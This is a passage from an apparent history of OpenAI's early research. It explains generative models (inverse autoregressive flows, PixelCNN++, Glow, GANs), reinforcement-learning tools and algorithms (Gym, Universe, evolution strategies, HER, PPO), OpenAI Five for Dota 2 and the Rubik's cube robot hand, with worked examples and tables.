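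They built their encoder from such inverse steps. It first draws a simple code z₀, as in an ordinary VAE, and then repeatedly applies zₜ = μₜ + σₜ · zₜ₋₁, where a network computes each entry of μₜ and σₜ from the earlier entries of zₜ₋₁. After T steps the log-probability of the code is

log q(z_T|x) = log q(z₀|x) − Σ log σₜ,ᵢ

with the sum running over all steps t and entries i. Results improved when they reversed the order of the entries between steps, so that the same ones did not always come first.

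On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the longest chain raised the estimated log-probability of a test image from −81.08 to −79.10 nats. The gap between this estimate and the lower bound narrowed from 3.0 to 1.7 nats, as expected with a more accurate encoder.

Kingma and colleagues reported 3.11 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. This measure is the average of −log₂ p(x), divided by the number of values in an image, and lower is better. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, or 3,072 values in total. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a model that has learned nothing and treats all 256 possibilities as equally likely scores log₂ 256 = 8. A model that scores 3.11 could in principle losslessly compress an average image from 24,576 bits to about 9,550. An improvement of 0.01 saves about 31 bits per image, which makes a typical test image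 around two billion times more probable under the model.

The best published score at the time was 3.00, from PixelRNN, an autoregressive DeepMind model that predicts images value by value. The VAE came close to that score and generated images much faster, taking 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 52 seconds for the related PixelCNN on the same graphics card. Kingma and colleagues acknowledged that their PixelCNN implementation was naive and that better code would narrow the gap, though PixelCNN would still have to generate images sequentially. Their VAE also had a new, deeper architecture, so its score cannot be attributed to the flow alone.

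### Deciding what the code should contain

Autoregressive models gave the best probabilities and VAEs gave useful codes, so it made sense to combine them by using an autoregressive model as the VAE's decoder. Earlier attempts had failed because the decoder learned to produce the data by itself, leaving no information in the code.

Many researchers blamed training difficulties. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that an empty code would usually be the best solution even if training worked perfectly. They treated the VAE as a method of compression. The average length of a compressed picture is

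E[−log p(x)] + E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))]

The second part is the penalty for the encoder's imperfect estimate, and in practice it never disappears if the code contains anything. A strong enough decoder can make the first part as small as possible without a code. Using the code would then only add the second part, so training leads the model to stop using it. The code will hold only what the decoder cannot model alone.

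Chen and colleagues used this to control what the code stored, by letting the decoder see only a small window of neighbouring pixels. The decoder could predict texture and the exact edges of a pen stroke from close neighbours, but not the overall shape, which had to go into the code. On MNIST the code carried 19.2 bits per image on average, compared with 37.3 bits in the same VAE with an ordinary decoder. Digits rebuilt from these codes kept their shape, though details such as stroke width sometimes changed.

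The method sometimes discarded important information. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, small patches matter more, and some rebuilt characters were no longer recognisable as the same character. With CIFAR-10 photographs, the code often dropped part of the colour, probably because a pixel's colour is easy to guess from its neighbours. Letting the decoder see those neighbours only in grey put the colour back into the code and made the objects easier to recognise. A person still had to decide which information mattered for each dataset, which was a limitation for a method meant to find structure without human guidance.

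Chen and colleagues also made the distribution of codes, p(z), more flexible by building it from an autoregressive flow. They proved that this is equivalent to giving the encoder an inverse autoregressive flow, except that it makes the decoder deeper without adding computation during training. Their best model reached 2.95 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, better than any earlier VAE and better than PixelRNN. Generating images was slower, however, because the decoder again had to produce pixels in order.

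### PixelCNN++

Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, dropped the code and improved the autoregressive model itself. PixelCNN, another DeepMind design, computes the probability of an image by multiplying the predicted probabilities of all its values, as a language model does with words. It treated the 256 options for each colour value as unrelated categories, so the network had to learn from examples that 127 is almost the same shade as 128. If some value never occurred in the training data, the network would learn to give it zero probability.

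Salimans and colleagues assumed instead that a continuous brightness lies behind each value and that the image file rounds it to the nearest whole number. They modelled the brightness as a mixture of a few bell-shaped curves called logistic distributions. With S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the probability of the value x is

P(x) = Σ πᵢ [S((x + 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ) − S((x − 0.5 − μᵢ)/sᵢ)]

where πᵢ, μᵢ and sᵢ are the weight, centre and width of curve i. The bracket is the area under the curve between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5. With one curve centred at 128 and a width of 4, the value 128 has a probability of 6.2% and 127 has 6.1%, so neighbouring shades get similar probabilities from the start. At the ends of the range, 0 and 255 also collect everything beyond them, which suits real photographs because they contain many fully bright pixels. About five curves were enough.

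Other changes made the network simpler or faster. It predicted the three colours of a pixel together, and it shrank the image in its middle layers to capture larger structures with less computation. Shortcut connections carried the lost detail around those layers, and the network failed to train without them. It scored 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, the best result anyone had reported, and OpenAI released the code.

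Salimans and colleagues also ran a side experiment that revealed a weakness in this score. They restricted the model to a window of 15 by 8 pixels, which excluded most of the image. It still scored 3.03, level with an improved version of PixelCNN, but its pictures had no overall structure. Most of the bits in a photograph are in fine local detail, so a model can get an excellent score without learning what a horse looks like.

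### Glow

Kingma and Dhariwal's Glow, which OpenAI released in July 2018, used a flow to model whole images, whereas the 2016 paper had used one only to improve a VAE's encoder. Glow uses one reversible function in place of a separate encoder and decoder. The function turns a picture into a code with as many numbers as the picture, and running it backwards turns random noise into a picture. Glow gives exact codes, does not need the VAE's lower bound, and produces all the pixels in parallel.

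Glow extended two earlier flows, NICE and RealNVP, by Laurent Dinh and colleagues. It repeats the same three operations, 32 times at each of three image scales for CIFAR-10. The input image is a grid of positions, each with several numbers called channels.

1. Each channel gets its own scale and offset. Kingma and Dhariwal set the starting values from a first batch of data, a technique from the weight normalization paper.
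2. At every position, the same square matrix W multiplies the list of channels. This mixes them, so that later steps can make any channel depend on any other. Earlier flows had only reversed the order of the channels, whereas Glow learns the mixing. For an image h positions high and w wide, the operation adds h · w · log |det W| to the log-probability.
3. The channels split into halves a and b. A neural network reads b and computes a scale s and an offset t, and half a becomes s·a + t while b stays as it is. To undo the step, the computer reads the unchanged b, recomputes s and t, subtracts t and divides by s. The network itself never has to run backwards. The table of slopes is triangular, as in the two-variable example, and the step adds Σ log |s|.

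The learned mixing in step 2 is the "invertible 1×1 convolution" of the paper's subtitle. Kingma and Dhariwal compared it with reversing the channels and with a fixed random shuffle, training each version three times. The learned mixing gave better probabilities and reached them in fewer training steps, but took about 7% more computing time. On CIFAR-10 the full model scored 3.35 bits per dimension against RealNVP's 3.49, and it also beat RealNVP on the five other datasets tested.

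The pictures attracted more attention than the scores. Kingma and Dhariwal trained Glow on 27,000 celebrity portraits, 256 pixels on each side, and it could generate a convincing new face in about 0.13 seconds on one graphics card. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), a leading machine-learning conference, called such sharp images unusual for a model that was neither autoregressive nor adversarial. Glow's codes also made editing easy. To make a face smile, Kingma and Dhariwal averaged the codes of smiling faces, subtracted the average for faces that weren't smiling, and added the difference to the face's code. They used labels only for this editing, not for training. OpenAI's announcement, *Glow* (2018), came with the source code and an online tool for editing faces this way.

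To help the model, they reduced the colour depth from 8 bits to 5. They also shrank the random noise to 70% of its normal spread, because the full spread gave noisy pictures. The portraits needed more hardware than the earlier work. Each processor could hold only one image at a time and each batch had 40, which implies around 40 processors. A small group could still run this, but no longer on a single machine.

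### The scores side by side

| Model | Type | Bits per dimension, CIFAR-10 | Bits per image | Score reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | none | 8.00 | 24,576 | Chen and colleagues |
| Deep Diffusion, 2015 | diffusion | 5.40 | 16,589 | Chen and colleagues |
| RealNVP, 2016 | flow | 3.49 | 10,721 | Kingma and Dhariwal |
| Glow, 2018 | flow | 3.35 | 10,291 | Kingma and Dhariwal |
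| VAE with inverse autoregressive flow, 2016 | VAE | 3.11 | 9,554 | Kingma and colleagues |
| PixelRNN, 2016 | autoregressive | 3.00 | 9,216 | Chen and colleagues |
| Variational lossy autoencoder, 2016 | VAE with autoregressive decoder | 2.95 | 9,062 | Chen and colleagues |
| PixelCNN++, 2017 | autoregressive | 2.92 | 8,970 | Salimans and colleagues |

Glow, the newest of the four OpenAI models, has the worst score among them. It needs about 1,300 more bits per image than PixelCNN++, and in their main results Kingma and Dhariwal compared it only with RealNVP. The comparison with PixelCNN++ is a little unfair to Glow, because a flow works with continuous numbers. Its users first add random noise to the whole-number pixel values, which can only make the score worse. When Salimans and colleagues treated the pixels that way in PixelCNN++, its score worsened from 2.92 to 3.11, so the noise could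 explain part of Glow's deficit, but probably not most of it. The VAE scores are estimates from random samples, while PixelCNN++ computes its probabilities exactly.

The table mostly reflects a trade-off that OpenAI described in its June 2016 post on generative models. According to the post, VAEs provided useful codes but produced blurry images, while autoregressive models had the best likelihoods but were slow to sample from and provided no simple code. Glow had somewhat worse likelihoods than autoregressive models, but it sampled faster and provided an exact code.

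### The adversarial papers

The same post credited the sharpest images to a different kind of model, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow had invented in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into pictures, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. A GAN does not compute the probability of a picture, so it has no score in bits per dimension. Kingma did not co-write either of OpenAI's main GAN papers from 2016, but Salimans and Chen each co-wrote at least one, so his team evidently was not strictly separate from its neighbours.

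GANs were hard to train. Because each of the two networks improves at the other's expense, training may never settle, and the generator may collapse into producing a single picture. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed several remedies. With "feature matching", the generator is trained to reproduce the average values inside one of the discriminator's layers, which is a steadier target than the discriminator's final output. With "minibatch discrimination", the discriminator is given information about how similar the pictures in a batch are to each other, so it can easily detect a generator that repeats itself.

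Salimans and colleagues also proposed an automatic measure of quality, the Inception score, which uses an existing image classifier, Inception. If y is the classifier's label for a picture x, the score is exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]). It is high when the classifier gives one label a high probability for each picture but the labels vary across pictures. They warned against training a model to maximise the score directly, because that would produce images that fool the classifier.

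The researchers showed online workers an equal mix of real and generated CIFAR-10 images, and the workers misjudged 21.3% of them. The researchers were right more than 95% of the time, so the fakes were less convincing than the workers' answers suggest. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the model produced fur, eyes and noses but did not assemble them into plausible animals. The techniques also improved image recognition. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the discriminator, which also served as a classifier, had an error rate of 18.6%, compared with 19.6% for the best earlier method.

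In InfoGAN, Chen, Duan and colleagues returned to the problem of learning useful codes. An ordinary GAN can use its input noise in ways that don't match separate features of the picture. They set aside part of the input as a code c and added a network Q, which is trained to recover c from the generated picture x. The generator receives a bonus, E[log Q(c|x)], that is larger when Q gives the correct code a higher probability. Adding a constant to this bonus gives a lower bound on the information that the picture carries about the code. The derivation, like the VAE's, relies on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

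The researchers trained the model on MNIST with one code that could take ten values and two that varied continuously. Without any labels, the ten values came to correspond to the ten digits, and the two continuous codes to the slant and width of the writing. Once a person had matched each value to a digit, the ten-value code classified digits with an error rate of 5%. Supervised programs, which had learned from labeled examples, did much better. The researchers had also given the model a strong hint by choosing ten values, since they knew how many digits there are.

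### What became of the methods

None of these models is now the standard way to generate images, though parts of several are still in use. Other researchers built on them directly for two or three years. In *Generative Flow via Invertible n × n Convolution* (2019), Truong, Duong and colleagues extended Glow's mixing step to use neighbouring positions. *PixelVAE++* (2019) paired a VAE with a PixelCNN++ decoder, much as Chen and colleagues had done. *Closing the Dequantization Gap* (2020) proves that PixelCNN++ is a single-layer flow, which gave it a latent code and let researchers stack it with other flows.

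Diffusion models then overtook them in image generation. A diffusion model adds noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The first such model, from 2015, has the worst score of any trained model in the table above. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made the idea work in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Their pictures rivalled those of the best GANs, although their score of 3.75 bits per dimension was worse than Glow's. The 2017 experiment with the small window had already suggested that a model's likelihood score might not reflect the quality of its pictures.

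Diffusion models had much in common with the earlier work. Mathematically, a diffusion model is a VAE with many layers of codes and a fixed encoder that only adds noise. Ho and his co-authors based their network on PixelCNN++, but replaced weight normalization with a different method. Kingma, by then at Google, and Salimans co-wrote *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021), which lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 2.65. Kingma lists it among his main contributions, alongside the VAE, Adam and Glow.

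The VAE has lasted best. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator from 2022, first compresses pictures with a kind of VAE and then runs the diffusion process on the much smaller codes, which takes far less computation. In 2024 the VAE paper won the ICLR conference's first Test of Time Award, according to Kingma's website. The VAE is a success for basic research, but it predates OpenAI.

The clearest practical use of flows was in speech. DeepMind used an inverse autoregressive flow in 2017 to speed up WaveNet, the speech generator behind Google Assistant, and Nvidia's WaveGlow adapted Glow to speech generation a year later. Flows were at a disadvantage in images because every step has to be reversible and the code must be as large as the picture, which limits the networks that designers can use. Some audio models still use weight normalization, but large language models use other kinds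 of normalization. Diffusion models overtook GANs in image quality around 2021, partly through Dhariwal's work at OpenAI. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) still describes the Inception score as a popular measure.

The autoregressive principle became the most influential, mainly in text. Transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaced the networks used in PixelCNN++, but large language models still multiply together predictions of one piece at a time. In 2016, Chen and colleagues wrote that autoregressive models were unpopular for learning useful descriptions of data because they have no code, but that it was "conceivable" that the network's ordinary internal values would be meaningful. OpenAI's language models later did develop meaningful internal values, without a bound, flow or separate code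 to encourage this.

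## Reinforcement learning, games and robots, 2016–2019

Most of OpenAI's best-known early projects used reinforcement learning. By 2017 its leaders thought this was the most likely route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Sutskever explained why in a June 2017 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published. He called self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, "a key path to AGI". The opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so the game never becomes too easy or too hard, and the agent can keep winning only by improving. The best strategy can be very complex even when the rules are simple, so Sutskever thought self-play gave researchers "something out of nothing".

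A month later he wrote that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years of experiments in a competitive simulation. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)". He thought OpenAI's Dota 2 program and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had validated it.

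Sutskever's argument explains why an agent would keep getting better at its game, but it gives much less reason to expect the skill to carry over to anything else. In its founding announcement, OpenAI had criticized chess programs because their skill did not carry over to other tasks. The leaders presumably expected the learning algorithm to carry over, even if the trained agent did not.

### Gym and Universe

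Researchers need to test learning algorithms on the same problems to compare them, which was awkward in 2016 because each collection of test problems had its own software. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) described a toolkit that gave all its problems the same two basic commands. "Reset" starts a new episode, such as one game, and returns the first observation. "Step" takes the agent's action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. A researcher could move an algorithm from balancing a pole to playing an Atari game with few changes. The first release also included simulated robots, the board game Go and exercises such as adding long numbers.

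Gym had a website with scoreboards, but Brockman and colleagues did not want a competition. They asked users to publish their code and explain their method, so that others could check whether someone had merely tuned an algorithm to one problem. They also wanted to know how quickly an algorithm learned. They wrote that anyone could raise a final score by adding computation, so ranking algorithms by that score would be "a comparison of computational resources rather than algorithm quality". Within three years, OpenAI's main result in reinforcement learning would itself come from adding computation.

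*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) described Gym as the de facto standard and presented a maintained successor. Among other changes, the successor clearly distinguishes episodes that end because the agent crashed from those that end because time ran out, which Gym did not. An algorithm should count no future reward after a crash, but after a time-out it should still estimate the reward the agent would have received by continuing.

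Universe, which OpenAI released in December 2016, turned ordinary programs into Gym environments by letting an agent see the pixels of a remote desktop and send back key presses and mouse movements. It launched with more than a thousand environments, mostly browser games. OpenAI hoped that a single agent trained on enough of them would quickly learn to use a game or website it had never seen.

This did not happen. In his June 2017 update, Sutskever admitted to being behind on only one item, the rapid learning of new games: "we're not where we want to be". The software was part of the problem. The games ran at human speed, with delays between a key press and its effect on the screen, which was far too slow for learning by trial and error. The agents also started with random parameters, so they knew nothing about words or buttons. Clicking at random almost never completes a task on a web page,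 so they got no reward to learn from. OpenAI eventually dropped Universe in favour of Gym Retro, which ran old console games in emulators.

Schulman said in his December 2025 interview that Universe had been the right idea but much too early. Karpathy, who had worked on agents for web pages as part of the project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel much the same in October 2025. He thought such agents first needed the knowledge that language models later supplied. I think they are right, since the agents that now operate computers through the screen are built on large language models. If so, more work on Universe itself would not have made it succeed in 2017.

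### Evolution strategies

The laboratory had more success with algorithms, notably three from 2017. Each trains a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Here the policy is a neural network with parameters θ that takes the situation s as input and outputs either an action or a probability π(a|s) for each possible action a.

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually try out random actions. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, revived an older method that randomly changes the network instead:

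1. Each of n processors draws a list of random numbers εᵢ from a bell curve and adds σεᵢ to the parameters θ, where σ sets the size of the change.
2. It plays a whole episode with the altered network and records the total reward Fᵢ.
3. The processors send each other their rewards.
4. Each of them computes the same new parameters, θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where α sets the size of the step.

Suppose the network has a single parameter, θ = 2, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Two processors draw +1 and −1, so they test 2.1 and 1.9, and earn rewards of 12 and 8. Multiplying each reward by its draw and adding the results gives 12 − 8 = 4. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 20, an estimate of how steeply the reward rises with θ. The new parameter is 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.2.

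The method suits large clusters because processors exchange little data. In ordinary training, they have to exchange a number for each parameter, and there may be millions. Salimans and colleagues gave every processor the others' random seeds in advance, so each could reconstruct all the noise and had to send only its reward. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

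After an hour of training on 720 processors, evolution strategies outperformed A3C, a leading DeepMind method trained for a day, on 23 of 51 Atari games and did worse on the other 28. Evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C on most games. They partly made up for this by not using backpropagation, which reduced the computation per episode by about two thirds.

Two of the five researchers, Salimans and Chen, were probably in the algorithms team. They also borrowed a normalization method from OpenAI's work on generative adversarial networks. Without it, a randomly altered network often took the same action whatever was on the screen, and learned nothing. Borrowing this method is a small example of the "shared cores" that OpenAI had promised between its basic research and its projects.

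### Hindsight experience replay

In many tasks the agent gets a reward only if it succeeds, and an untrained agent rarely does. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced HER, a method that lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the result as if it had been the goal. They compared this to learning ice hockey, where a player who shoots the puck to the right of the net has still learned a shot that would score if the net were further to the right.

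HER works with algorithms that learn a function Q(s, a, g), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s while pursuing goal g. Training moves Q towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g), which is the immediate reward r plus the value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′, slightly reduced by a factor γ. HER adds one step to the usual procedure:

1. The agent receives a goal, plays an episode and stores every move with its reward.
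2. The computer stores the same moves again, but replaces the goal with a situation that the agent actually reached later in the episode, and recalculates the rewards.
3. It trains Q on random samples of both kinds of record.

Relabelling an episode with a different goal is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do to the world. For example, an agent might have to turn 0000 into 1111 by flipping one digit at a time, with a reward of −1 for every step that does not reach the goal. If it ends at 0110, it has received −1 at every step, but the same episode is a success when relabelled with 0110 as the goal.

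Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on this game. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible states, so random search is hopeless. DQN, the DeepMind algorithm behind the early Atari results, could solve the game with at most 13 digits on its own and up to 50 with HER.

They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box. The standard algorithm failed at all three tasks, but with HER it learned them almost perfectly. Rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to its target, the obvious alternative, did not work with or without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because clumsy pushes reduced its reward. When the researchers moved the lifting policy to a real robot, it succeeded in two of five attempts. After they retrained it with random errors in the box's position, it succeeded in all five.

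Sutskever described HER to Musk as "non-obvious, simple, and effective", which seems fair. It is the kind of result people hope for from basic research, an idea that can be stated in a sentence, is very easy to add, and makes previously impossible tasks possible. Researchers still build on it, as in *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026).

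### Proximal policy optimization

The algorithm that mattered most to OpenAI addressed a practical problem with methods that adjust the probabilities of actions: their data go out of date. The agent collects experience with its current policy, but each training step changes that policy. Discarding the data after one step is wasteful, but taking many steps on the same data can change the policy so much that it collapses. Schulman's earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), put a hard limit on the size of each change. It worked well but was complicated and did not suit some kinds of network.

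Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get a similar effect. Their method, PPO, repeats four steps:

1. Several copies of the agent act for a fixed number of steps with the current policy, π_old.
2. For every action, the computer estimates the advantage Â, meaning how much better things went than a second network had predicted for that situation.
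3. It makes several passes over these data, changing the parameters to increase the objective below.
4. The result becomes the new π_old, and the computer discards the data.

The objective depends on the ratio r = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), which shows how much more probable the action has become since the agent took it:

L = E[min(r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â)]

E is the average over the data, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues used ε = 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table applies this to an action that originally had a probability of 0.25.

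| Advantage Â | New probability | Ratio r | r · Â | Clipped r · Â | Objective (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| +2 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.40 | 1.6 | −3.2 | −2.4 | −3.2 |

If the action was good, raising its probability from 0.25 to 0.30 improves the objective, but raising it further to 0.40 adds nothing. If the action was bad, cutting its probability below 0.20 adds nothing either. In the last row, training has made a bad action more probable, perhaps as a side effect of changes meant for other situations. Taking the smaller value keeps the full penalty of −3.2, so the next steps push the probability back down. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes without forbidding them, so PPO doesn't need TRPO's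 more complex mathematics.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that 0 meant a random policy and 1 the best result. PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy. The results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO had the best average score over the whole of training, a measure that favors fast learning, in 30 games. But ACER, a more complicated algorithm, had the best score at the end of training in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO.

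People used PPO because it was easy to program and seldom broke, though it was not clearly the strongest algorithm available. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) quotes a post in which OpenAI said PPO had become its default "because of its ease of use and good performance". PPO later became the usual algorithm for training language models on human preferences.

### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and most of the map is hidden at any moment. Professionals play it for large prizes.

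OpenAI began with a one-on-one version of Dota 2. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that every experiment already used more than a thousand processor cores, and that the program would master this version in a month. By mid-July the program had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who was among the top 30 in North America, though people could still defeat it "by playing weirdly". On 11 August it beat the world's best one-on-one players. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The full game needed more compute, and this became one of the leaders' main arguments for raising money.

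*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the program for the full game. Identical copies of one network, with about 159 million parameters, controlled the five heroes. The network played four-fifths of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat earlier strategies. The team trained it with PPO and used Kingma's Adam to set the parameter updates. They had also considered evolution strategies and other methods, but PPO was the first to make any progress.

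OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers describing everything a human player could find out, such as the position and health of each visible unit, instead of images of the screen. Producing images for every training game would have taken many times more computing power. This design was very different from the Universe plan of one agent that looks at pixels. The researchers also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including which items to buy, and gave extra rewards for things like collecting gold, because rewarding only victory did not work well enough.

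Training ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The game and the program both kept changing, and restarting training each time would have been far too expensive. The team developed a technique it called surgery, which altered the network while keeping its behaviour the same, for example by giving a new input no influence at first. The team used surgery more than twenty times. At its peak the system trained on 1,536 graphics processors, and the whole run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total was roughly 6.7 × 10²² operations.

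In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two exhibition games against professionals at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning champions, Team OG, by two games to none. Over four days that month anyone could play against it online, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but excluding them only lowers the figure to about 99%. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it.

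The match was still narrower than OpenAI had planned. In December 2018 Altman had told Musk that the final tournament would be "on an unrestricted game", after which OpenAI would "call model-free RL complete". (Model-free methods such as PPO learn what to do without learning to predict what will happen.) But OpenAI Five could play with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the researchers removed several items. Within those limits, it was better than any human team.

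### What Dota taught about compute

The OpenAI Five team scaled up an existing learning algorithm and did the engineering needed to make that work. The system did not need the advances in generative models and reinforcement learning that OpenAI had expected in 2016. It contained no generative model, and its learning algorithm was already public a year before training began. Compared with AlphaGo, the batches were 50 to 150 times larger, the network was 20 times larger, and training took 25 times as long. The program kept getting stronger for most of ten months.

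Long-term planning is the clearest case in which scale achieved what researchers had thought would require a new idea. In their 2017 paper on evolution strategies, Salimans and colleagues wrote that ordinary reinforcement learning "needs hierarchy to succeed" at long-term strategy, meaning separate layers for making plans and choosing single moves. OpenAI Five had no such layers. Its agents made about 20,000 decisions per game, and a skilled version played even better after the team trained it to consider rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead.

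The experiments also show that compute was not enough. In early training, a batch eight times larger made learning only about 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same level took roughly three times as much compute in total. Using each piece of data two or three times halved the speed of learning, and data only a few minutes old slowed it considerably. Berner and colleagues concluded that good data mattered even more than the amount of compute. After the OG match they trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. It used about a fifth of the compute, since much of the original compute had gone into working out how to train the system, and it beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

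I therefore take the lesson to be that a simple, known algorithm kept improving far past the point where many researchers expected it to stall, as long as a good engineering team kept it supplied with fresh data. This is a more careful claim than "more compute wins", and it holds where a computer can generate unlimited data. Berner and colleagues extended their claim only to two-sided contests that can run in hundreds of thousands of simulations at once, and very little paid work fits that description.

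### The robot hand

Robots were a harder test because researchers cannot speed up or copy the real world. In June 2017 Sutskever promised Musk that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls, using HER and training in simulation. The hand did not solve the cube until October 2019, and it learned with PPO rather than HER.

The first result came in 2018, when a human-like robot hand with five fingers learned to turn a block to a requested position. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so the team used domain randomization. They trained the policy in many slightly different simulations, varying things like friction and the size of the block, in the hope that reality would fall within the range. The real hand averaged 18.8 turns in a row, out of a maximum of 50. About a year later, after changes to the hardware, the same policy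 averaged only 4.

People had chosen those ranges by hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let the computer choose them:

1. Training begins in a single simulation, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. From time to time, the computer sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there.
3. If the policy does well, the range widens slightly. If it does badly, the range shrinks.

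With the same training time and otherwise identical settings, this raised the average for the block from 2.7 turns to 13.3. At the largest scale, the average reached 32. So in robotics, a new idea made a large difference at a fixed amount of compute, and more compute improved the results further.

For the cube, ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube. Training used 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 cores each over several months, and gave the policy about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy ten times on a very difficult scramble that took 43 successful moves to solve.

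| Training | Sensing of the cube's faces | Average moves | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
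| Same policy | cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy failed eight times out of ten, and it never finished when it relied on cameras alone. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Most scrambles need fewer moves than those tested, so the hand would have done better with a typical cube.

The robot hand's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions was more impressive than its success rate. It could still make several moves wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked it with a toy giraffe, though its training had included none of these. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips in the same trial took about 4 seconds. Flips slowed down again when the researchers erased the network's short-term memory. The policy seems to have learned to infer the properties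 of the particular hand and cube it was controlling.

In July 2017, Sutskever predicted that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years. It was not, and OpenAI later closed its robotics team.

### Was the games programme a mistake?

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy called OpenAI's early emphasis on games a misstep. He said he had doubted even then that games would lead to AGI, and had wanted agents that did useful work in the real world, such as accounting.

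This seems right to me as a judgement on the "credible path". Self-play produced superb players of particular games, but the general ability Sutskever hoped for came from predicting text. In their 2017 emails, the leaders never explained how an agent that could win at Dota would learn to understand a contract or a proof.

But Karpathy's alternative, web agents, also failed, because they could not work until there were good language models. Sutskever had admitted in 2016 that the field was doing badly with language, so it was not an obvious bet. Games at least gave a clear score and endless data, which made them a good place to test what happens when a laboratory adds compute. By December 2018 Altman was telling Musk about "fast progress on language", in the same email as his plans for the last Dota tournament.

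## The case for more computing power and the capped-profit company, 2017–2019

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that computing clusters mattered less than ideas. Sixteen months later, he told Musk that OpenAI could not accomplish its projects "even in theory" without far more hardware. He explained why in two emails, dated 12 June and 12 July 2017, which OpenAI published in December 2024. These emails are the clearest surviving explanation of why the leaders changed their minds.

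### Sutskever's argument

A laboratory can use a cluster to run one big experiment quickly, or to run many experiments side by side. The June email built an argument on this distinction:

1. Running big experiments quickly brings "95% of progress". Running many experiments is much less useful.
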